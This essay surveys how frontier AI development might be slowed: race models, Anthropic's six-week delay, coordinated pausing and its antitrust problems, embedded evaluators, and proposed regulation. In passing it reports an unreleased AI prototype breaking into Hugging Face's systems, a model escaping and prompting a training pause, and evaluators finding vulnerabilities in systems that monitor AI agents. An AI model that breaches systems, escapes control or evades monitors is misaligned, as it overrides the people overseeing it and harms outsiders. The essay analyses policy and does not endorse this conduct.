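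Two-player models are also simpler than the real race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. It also treats the speed of safety research as fixed and equal on both sides, although governments could speed it up by spending more.

Most of these models also assume that one side's slowdown leaves the other's speed unchanged. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American ones by training on their AI models' outputs, and could steal their models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Slowing alone would therefore hurt the United States less than the simple table suggests, though China would probably still gain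 ground.

### The case for letting each company set its own pace

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI companies most of their chips, rejected the idea that companies need to slow down together. Zuckerberg argued that a careless company hurts itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him saying people won't want agents "that are misaligned with them and that don't do what they ask". According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that every lab can choose the pace it needs to train safely. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security reasons, without calling for everyone else to do the same first.

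On the same day, Huang told a conference that companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Huamani also quotes him as saying that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws are needed.

If they are right, customers and courts already punish a reckless company, so racing alone is worth less than the 4 shown in the two-company table, perhaps less than 3. The argument is quite strong for products. A company whose agent deletes users' files will lose customers, and it gains very little by releasing the agent two months early.

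Market pressure for safety is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Hugging Face didn't choose to use the OpenAI prototype that broke into its systems, so it could not have protected itself by switching to a competitor. Liability is supposed to cover such cases, but nobody could sue after an accident that killed everyone, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has a reason to accept risks that are far too large.

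A game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), based on earlier work by Domingos and Han, is close to the world that Zuckerberg describes. Two companies race for nine rounds on average. An unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1, and the unsafe move always earns more in that round. But unsafe moves also add to a risk that the company will lose everything it has won. If that risk is high enough, even a selfish company has good reason to be careful. However, one company's recklessness never destroys what the other has earned in this game, while the case for collective limits is mainly about harm that spreads.

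In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei asks for regulation in addition to existing liability rules, which he thinks are not enough on their own. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

### What evidence would decide between them?

Zuckerberg and Amodei make different predictions about how companies behave when a rival catches up. If competition weakens safety, we would expect companies to test for less time and release sooner when the race is close. We would expect testing time to depend on how dangerous the model is, regardless of rivals' release plans, if customers and liability determine how fast companies move. Checking this would require dated records from several companies showing when each model finished training, what tests it went through, and when staff and customers got access.

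Zuckerberg's view would also gain support if OpenAI lost business because of the Hugging Face breach, especially if the customers who left had suffered no harm themselves. Large court awards to outsiders would support it too, as would evidence that insurers charged careless companies much more.

Disclosures of computing power could test another of Zuckerberg's claims, that Meta commits a significant majority of its compute to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for customers. Real figures would show whether serving customers takes priority over that research.

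The evidence so far on whether companies will slow down on their own is mixed. Meta's delay of Muse shows that companies sometimes hold back a product without an agreement, though it delayed a release, not a training run. OpenAI went further by pausing training and shifting resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. But it did so after a model escaped, whereas the incentives Zuckerberg describes are meant to work before anything goes wrong.

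### What happened when Anthropic slowed down alone?

Anthropic's delay is a better test because the company says that no incident prompted it. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if safety and security are not good enough by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release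 of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities very little. The median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can develop better training methods for the January run and keep improving current models through post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

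In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a similar point about an industry-wide limit on pretraining. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit, preferably along with limits on research.

Anthropic's other experiment is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. This could matter more, despite sounding much smaller, because it delays one of the main inputs to progress, the AI systems that do part of the research, and does so again with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence.

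| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

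Even the longer waits have a limited effect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All four estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, and Lifland stresses that the figures for waiting periods are very uncertain.

One company can also achieve only so much by slowing down alone. If Anthropic were three months ahead and stopped completely, the next company would reach the same point three months later, or somewhat later than that if that company had relied on copying Anthropic. If Anthropic were behind, stopping might not delay the first dangerous system at all.

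So a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks, and investors don't necessarily punish it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, although the company had other news that day. But a step that delays progress by only days is a weak test of the prisoner's dilemma, which mainly predicts that companies will avoid restraint that sets them back a lot. A stronger test would be for Anthropic to also halt capabilities research for months while its rivals carried on.

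Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic has given up by pausing. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether the company had already finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend the time on post-training anyway. A second commenter replies that someone inside would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

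## Could AI companies agree among themselves to slow down?

Anthropic's six-week delay could have only a limited effect while its competitors kept developing. An agreement among companies would solve that problem, and many designs have been proposed. Companies can probably agree on tests, outside inspectors and warnings about dangerous incidents with little legal risk. A binding promise to stop development is much harder because it may well be illegal under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. By early December 2026, no frontier companies had announced such a promise.

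### Pausing when a model fails a test

The most developed design is "coordinated pausing", by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it works:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
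4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The shared pause distinguishes this from OpenAI's promise to stop at "critical" risk. If only the company that fails the test has to stop, it loses ground to its rivals, so it has a good reason to test leniently. If its rivals have to stop too, it loses much less by testing honestly.

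Under the shared pause, a company in third place also gains if its own failure stops work at the two ahead of it, so it may be in no hurry to fix the problem. Somebody else should therefore probably decide when work resumes. Somebody also has to decide which models are "similar", which is hard when companies keep their training methods secret.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions. In the voluntary one, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the contractual one, the companies sign an agreement that commits them all. In the auditor-run version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

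This choice matters because, as in the two-company race, a promise to slow down needs a large enough penalty for cheating and a good enough chance of detecting it. The only penalty for breaking a voluntary pause is bad publicity, and outsiders may never notice a secret training run. A contract can set a large penalty, and an auditor makes detection more likely.

### Conditions for a pause that companies would trust

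In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, set out the conditions under which Anthropic would pause development. According to Felstead, it wanted several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and "who adjudicates". Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so.

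Coordinated pausing supplies some of these terms. A failed test starts the pause, meeting safety thresholds ends it, and in one version an auditor oversees the process. But the Institute acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build. A conditional offer also doesn't settle who stops first. If every company promises to stop once it can see that the others have stopped, they can all continue racing without breaking the promise.

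On 3 September, five state legislators, the lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. It was unusual for lawmakers to ask the companies they regulate to write their own rules. The sponsors explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and said they did not want the framework to replace legislation. They left the companies to decide what would trigger a slowdown, what limit would apply and what the penalty would be for breaking it.

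### Amodei's three steps

Later that month Amodei proposed a plan in three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's | Anthropic began in October, and OpenAI has said it will follow |
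| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged data and ideas, but there is no joint limit |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. He also ranks possible global agreements by difficulty, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

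An agreement limited to democracies can gain only as much time as their companies' lead over China, however much those companies slow down. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is six months and American companies cut their speed in half. China catches up after 12 months, during which the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months. If they stop completely, China catches up after six months, so they also gain six months.

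That is less than the "year or two" Amodei hopes for, unless the lead is at the top of his range. This estimate is based on the assumption that Chinese developers will keep up their current pace, but they might slow down if they had less American work to copy. Even twice as much time would be far less than the many years Lifland thinks alignment needs.

The most concrete proposal for a common limit came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in November. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

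Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, an average probability (geometric mean) of one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08. A perplexity of 7 gives a loss of 1.95. Better models have lower loss, so a limit would set a minimum loss that no company's next model could go below until the safety work had caught up.

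On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply. He finds loss useful for research and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit based on it would miss those gains, as would any limit on pretraining alone. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so they would have to agree on a common one before they could compare their figures.

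### A standards body, or rivals as reviewers

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for. American stockbrokers already fund a similar body, FINRA, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. Its power comes largely from the government, since brokers generally have to belong to it and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. An AI standards body without that backing would have less power over a company that wanted to leave.

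Companies can also use private standards bodies to shut out competitors. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let the antitrust verdict against the manufacturers stand in *Allied Tube* (1988). AI companies that funded and staffed their own standards body might likewise write rules that favored their way of building models.

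Elon Musk has suggested that competing AI companies review one another. Their staff would be well qualified, because few people outside the frontier companies know as much about how models go wrong. American nuclear operators have used reviewers from other power companies since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but those companies seldom compete for the same customers. Reviewers from OpenAI would be examining a product they hoped to beat, so they would have a strong motive to find faults and some interest in learning its methods. An outside auditor is a safer choice for any review that could stop a company's work.

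All of these ideas leave much of the policing to the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves at all.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that now exists. He wants them to check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they should be able to observe a model as it is trained, follow the decisions about it, and speak directly to staff.

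METR's team started in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have workspace and company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into.

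METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories that they defined beforehand, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. METR's November assessment was heavily redacted as a result, though METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers METR's earlier pilot with four companies, reports no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

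An agreement to slow down would run into the same conflict. Before believing that Anthropic had slowed down, OpenAI would want to see roughly the evidence that Anthropic removed, which is also what Anthropic would least want to show it. Embedded evaluators can help only if competitors believe what they report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside large banks, which makes it sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, and the bank has no say over what they report to their superiors, who can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, but it can tell the public what it found, while bank examiners' reports stay confidential.

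Evaluators' funding is another weak point. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will nevertheless pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue. It would matter far more to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which leads the project. National banks in the United States also pay for their examiners, but the regulator sets the fees and the banks can't hire a different examiner. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators'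 funding, access and independence.

There is decent evidence that inside access turns up real problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One person each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. But giving evaluators access also creates a new way for thieves to get in. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

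A shared pause would also require comparable results. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as warning that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. She also points out that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If one company tests the bare model and another tests the model with its surrounding software, a failed test means something different at each, and neither company will accept that the other's failure should stop its own work.

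### Why an effective pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement seriously harms competition. The companies can then answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

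A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without hearing the justification. One is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce, develop or sell. Suppose five AI companies agree to release nothing new for six months. Normally, a new model from one of them would push down the price of the others' older models as well as its own. Without that pressure, customers pay more, whether the companies feared a catastrophe or wanted to avoid competing, and under the per se rule a court doesn't have to determine which motive they had.

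Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a formal pausing agreement risks falling under this rule. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output. But the Court judged the limits in that case, which were on televised college football, under the more lenient rule of reason, because sports teams can't produce a competition without some rules among themselves. It still struck the limits down. AI companies would have trouble using the same argument, since they have been selling models for years without any agreement.

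Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not argue in their defence that it was bad in their profession. The Court added that an industry that needs special treatment should ask Congress for an exemption.

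Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who were never customers. The second reason doesn't distinguish AI very well, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer. A better distinction is that the engineers banned price bidding on all projects, simple or complicated, while a pause that begins with a failed test and ends with a fix is much narrower. A court might accept that distinction, but a company that relied on it would be taking a large risk.

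Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause work are also evidence against it:

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No company will stop without some assurance about the others | It is the agreement that Section 1 requires |
| Notification | The others have to know when to stop | It shows competitors coordinating their plans |
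| Verification | Cheating has to be visible | It shows competitors monitoring one another's output |
| Consequences for cheating | Racing has to cost more than it gains | It shows that the companies meant the promise to bind |

The law also makes the pause harder to enforce. If one company broke the contract and the others sued, it could defend itself by arguing that the contract was illegal. If it won, it would face no penalty, and the companies would be back in the original race.

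An auditor helps somewhat, because each company contracts with the auditor and not with its competitors. Felstead considers this version more defensible. But if everyone understands that a failure at Anthropic will halt work at OpenAI, the separate contracts still function like a single restriction on output.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so truly independent decisions, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, are safe. Pachocki's common limits would be a borderline case, because each company would adopt them individually but while watching what the others did. Copying a competitor is not illegal in itself. However, in *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to impose certain restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy although nobody had proved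 that they ever spoke to one another. A public offer to pause if others pause, followed by a pause at every company, might look similar.

OpenAI's charter has had a related problem for years. It promises that if a careful, like-minded project gets close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that only stopping competition could count as OpenAI's own decision. But assisting presumably requires the other company's consent, which might turn the promise into an unlawful agreement.

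It is unclear how much antitrust law deters companies in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly tested each other's models in 2025 without legal trouble, though they tested only models already on the market, possibly because they feared regulators. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. Altman is right about most safety work, including embedded evaluators, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to object to an agreement to stop development. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had promised not to. Customers might find it hard to prove what they lost from the delay of a model that had not been trained, but they could more easily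 show that they had paid too much for existing models.

### Would European law be kinder?

European companies and American ones that sell in Europe must also obey Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", a phrase that describes a pause even more directly than the American rule does.

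But Article 101 has a third paragraph, which allows a restrictive agreement if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies still face competition in a substantial part of the market.

In principle, companies can use this defence for any agreement, including the kinds that American courts condemn without considering possible justifications. The companies must prove all four points themselves.

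European competition law has precedents for both allowing and punishing agreements among rivals to limit their products. In 1999 the European Commission cleared an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient machines, estimating that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

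An AI pause combines elements of both, because the most capable model may also be the most dangerous. A short pause tied to one dangerous capability would have a fair chance of being judged indispensable, and companies could keep competing over the models they already sold. An open-ended slowdown would be much harder to justify on these grounds. European clearance also would not protect companies from a lawsuit in California.

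### Ways to make a pause lawful

The quickest remedy is guidance from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. Felstead would like new guidelines to specify when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Companies would then know how the agencies intended to treat a pause, but guidelines do not bind courts, customers or state attorneys general.

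Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a specific plan. This takes companies more work than relying on guidelines, because they have to describe their plan, but it can be quick. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer requests about public-health projects within a week. As with guidelines, other people can still sue.

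A narrow safe harbour would require legislation from Congress. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an existing law on joint research, guarantees qualifying projects the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. The amendment would have to say explicitly that safety counts as a justification. If Congress merely moved pauses from the per se rule to the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would still prevent the companies from using safety to justify them.

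Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would let a developer warn its competitors about a failed test, but it would not by itself let them all agree to stop development.

The cleanest solution is a statute requiring companies to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a statute soon, though Amodei outlined legislation in November that includes speed limits. Companies may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government.

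A state might also be able to protect an AI pause from federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to support prices. The programme would have been an illegal cartel if the growers had arranged it among themselves, but California had imposed it. The September call by state legislators gave no such protection, because it only urged companies to act. Later cases also require the state to actively supervise a private arrangement, so state officials would have to review the AI companies' decisions and be able to overrule them.

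## What powers would national laws give a regulator?

A law that orders every frontier company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem that companies face if they coordinate a slowdown themselves. In September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally doing so (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A law would also bind companies that would rather not take part. Amodei has warned that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

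Some legal powers over AI affect the speed of development much more than others. Requiring developers to publish safety plans barely affects it, while requiring a licence to start a large training run could almost determine it. American states and the European Union have mostly enacted the milder powers. Members of Congress have proposed stronger ones, but Congress has passed none.

Unless a statute creates its own procedure, a company could challenge the use of most of these powers by asking a federal court to set aside the agency's final order. Judges check that the agency stayed within its powers and gave sensible reasons, but they don't usually redo the technical assessment. The order normally stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

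### Disclosure

Disclosure laws require companies to tell the government and the public about the AI they develop, without restricting what they develop. California, New York and Illinois each have such a law for frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

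California's SB 53 applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell a state office about serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report such incidents. In California, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

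None of the three laws limits how fast AI is developed, and in September their sponsors asked companies to negotiate a slowdown among themselves. But SB 53 can turn a company's promise into a legal duty, because a company has to follow the framework it publishes. If OpenAI's framework includes its pledge to pause at "critical" risk, continuing past that point could violate the law. This is a weak constraint, since a $1 million penalty is trivial for OpenAI and a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

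The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9925), would create a similar duty nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers developers that in the previous three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the minimum requirements.

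### Required testing

A testing law requires an outside assessment in addition to the company's own. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways, such as a model evading human control.

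This standard is very hard to apply, because a verifier would have to weigh future cures for disease against a small chance of mass death. In Bostrom's calculations, the answer depends heavily on whose interests count. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict, since they lose their licence if models they approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A cautious verifier might therefore list every problem it can think of.

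Two Senate bills would put the government in charge of testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a mandatory review programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. The penalty for non-compliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's summary. The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, from the Democrat Mark Warner, would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the models' parameters at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's summary puts the minimum fine at $100,000 for each day a model stays available in breach of the rule.

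Like other rules on release, a review of this kind delays customers' access more than it delays research, since the company can keep using the model internally during the 21 days. Required testing affects the pace of development only if it comes before training or internal use, or if someone can act on a bad result.

Testing also requires qualified testers. In September, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Lau and colleagues, these laws set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

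### The power to block a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed regulating AI much like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release if it found the risk unacceptable, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

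By November he wanted considerably more. His five principles for legislation, in the order in which Amodei lists them, are:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, along with public disclosure of serious incidents.
- **Mandatory testing** by government agencies or organisations they license.
- **Embedded evaluators** at every frontier company.
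- **A speed limit** to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing the frontier**, which means moderating how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block training and internal use as well as release. AI models can do harm before release, unlike aircraft, which do little harm until they carry passengers. An unreleased prototype took part in the Hugging Face breach. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He still prefers the government's judgment to that of companies assessing their own products.

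In September, Senate negotiators were working on a narrower version that would let the government block unsafe models and place a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Courts usually enforce it after harm occurs, so it works more like liability than a limit on the pace of development.

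The European Union already has a limited power to block AI models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If these steps fall short, the Commission can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

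The Act does not limit the pace of development. It applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer could train a stronger model in Texas and use it for research there without asking EU regulators. Companies would still want to keep their European customers, so the Act may make them more careful about what they release.

### Licences for training runs

A company that needs a licence must wait for the agency to grant it, but if the agency only has the power to block a model, the company can go ahead unless the agency acts. Altman suggested licences for the most capable models when he testified to the Senate in 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body later that year. The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers but not the developers. The power to block training that Amodei proposes is closer to licensing developers, but the government would still have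 to show that a run is too dangerous.

A developer would normally need an agency's approval before starting a training run above some amount of compute. It would submit its plans, test results from earlier models and security arrangements, and the agency would approve the plans, refuse them or attach conditions. The developer could appeal against a refusal, but winning in court would usually only get it a new decision from the same agency.

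Licensing could control the pace of AI development quite precisely. If the agency allowed each company one training run a year, no more than twice as large as its last, the compute a company used for training could at most double each year. The agency's staffing would also limit development. If it needed three months to review each application and could handle only two at once, it would approve at most eight runs a year across the industry, even if the rest were safe.

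A law that required a licence only for new training runs would not regulate progress from post-training and better methods. A company that was refused a licence for a new run could use its existing models to look for ways to make progress without that run.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's fourth principle addresses this gap. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data, which companies have let them do for years. At the other, models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow that.

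Amodei suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this could increase over time.

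METR's figures give a rough idea of how much this would hold researchers back. Suppose a company's newest model has a time horizon of 27 hours, horizons double every 3.6 months, and the company improves its models continuously. Its researchers would then have to work with an older model:

| Waiting period | Time horizon of the best model researchers could use |
|---|---|
| None | 27 hours |
| 14 days | About 25 hours |
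| 60 days | About 18 hours |
| 90 days | About 15 hours |

A model with a 15-hour horizon is still very useful, so the limit would slow research without stopping it. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

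His estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater". The law could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, instead of with the previous version.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because using a model to improve AI can look much like using it to write any other software. For example, an engineer might ask the newest model to fix a slow database that holds training data, and it is unclear whether that would count as improving AI. Embedded evaluators could look into cases like this, but the agency would first have to write rules for them.

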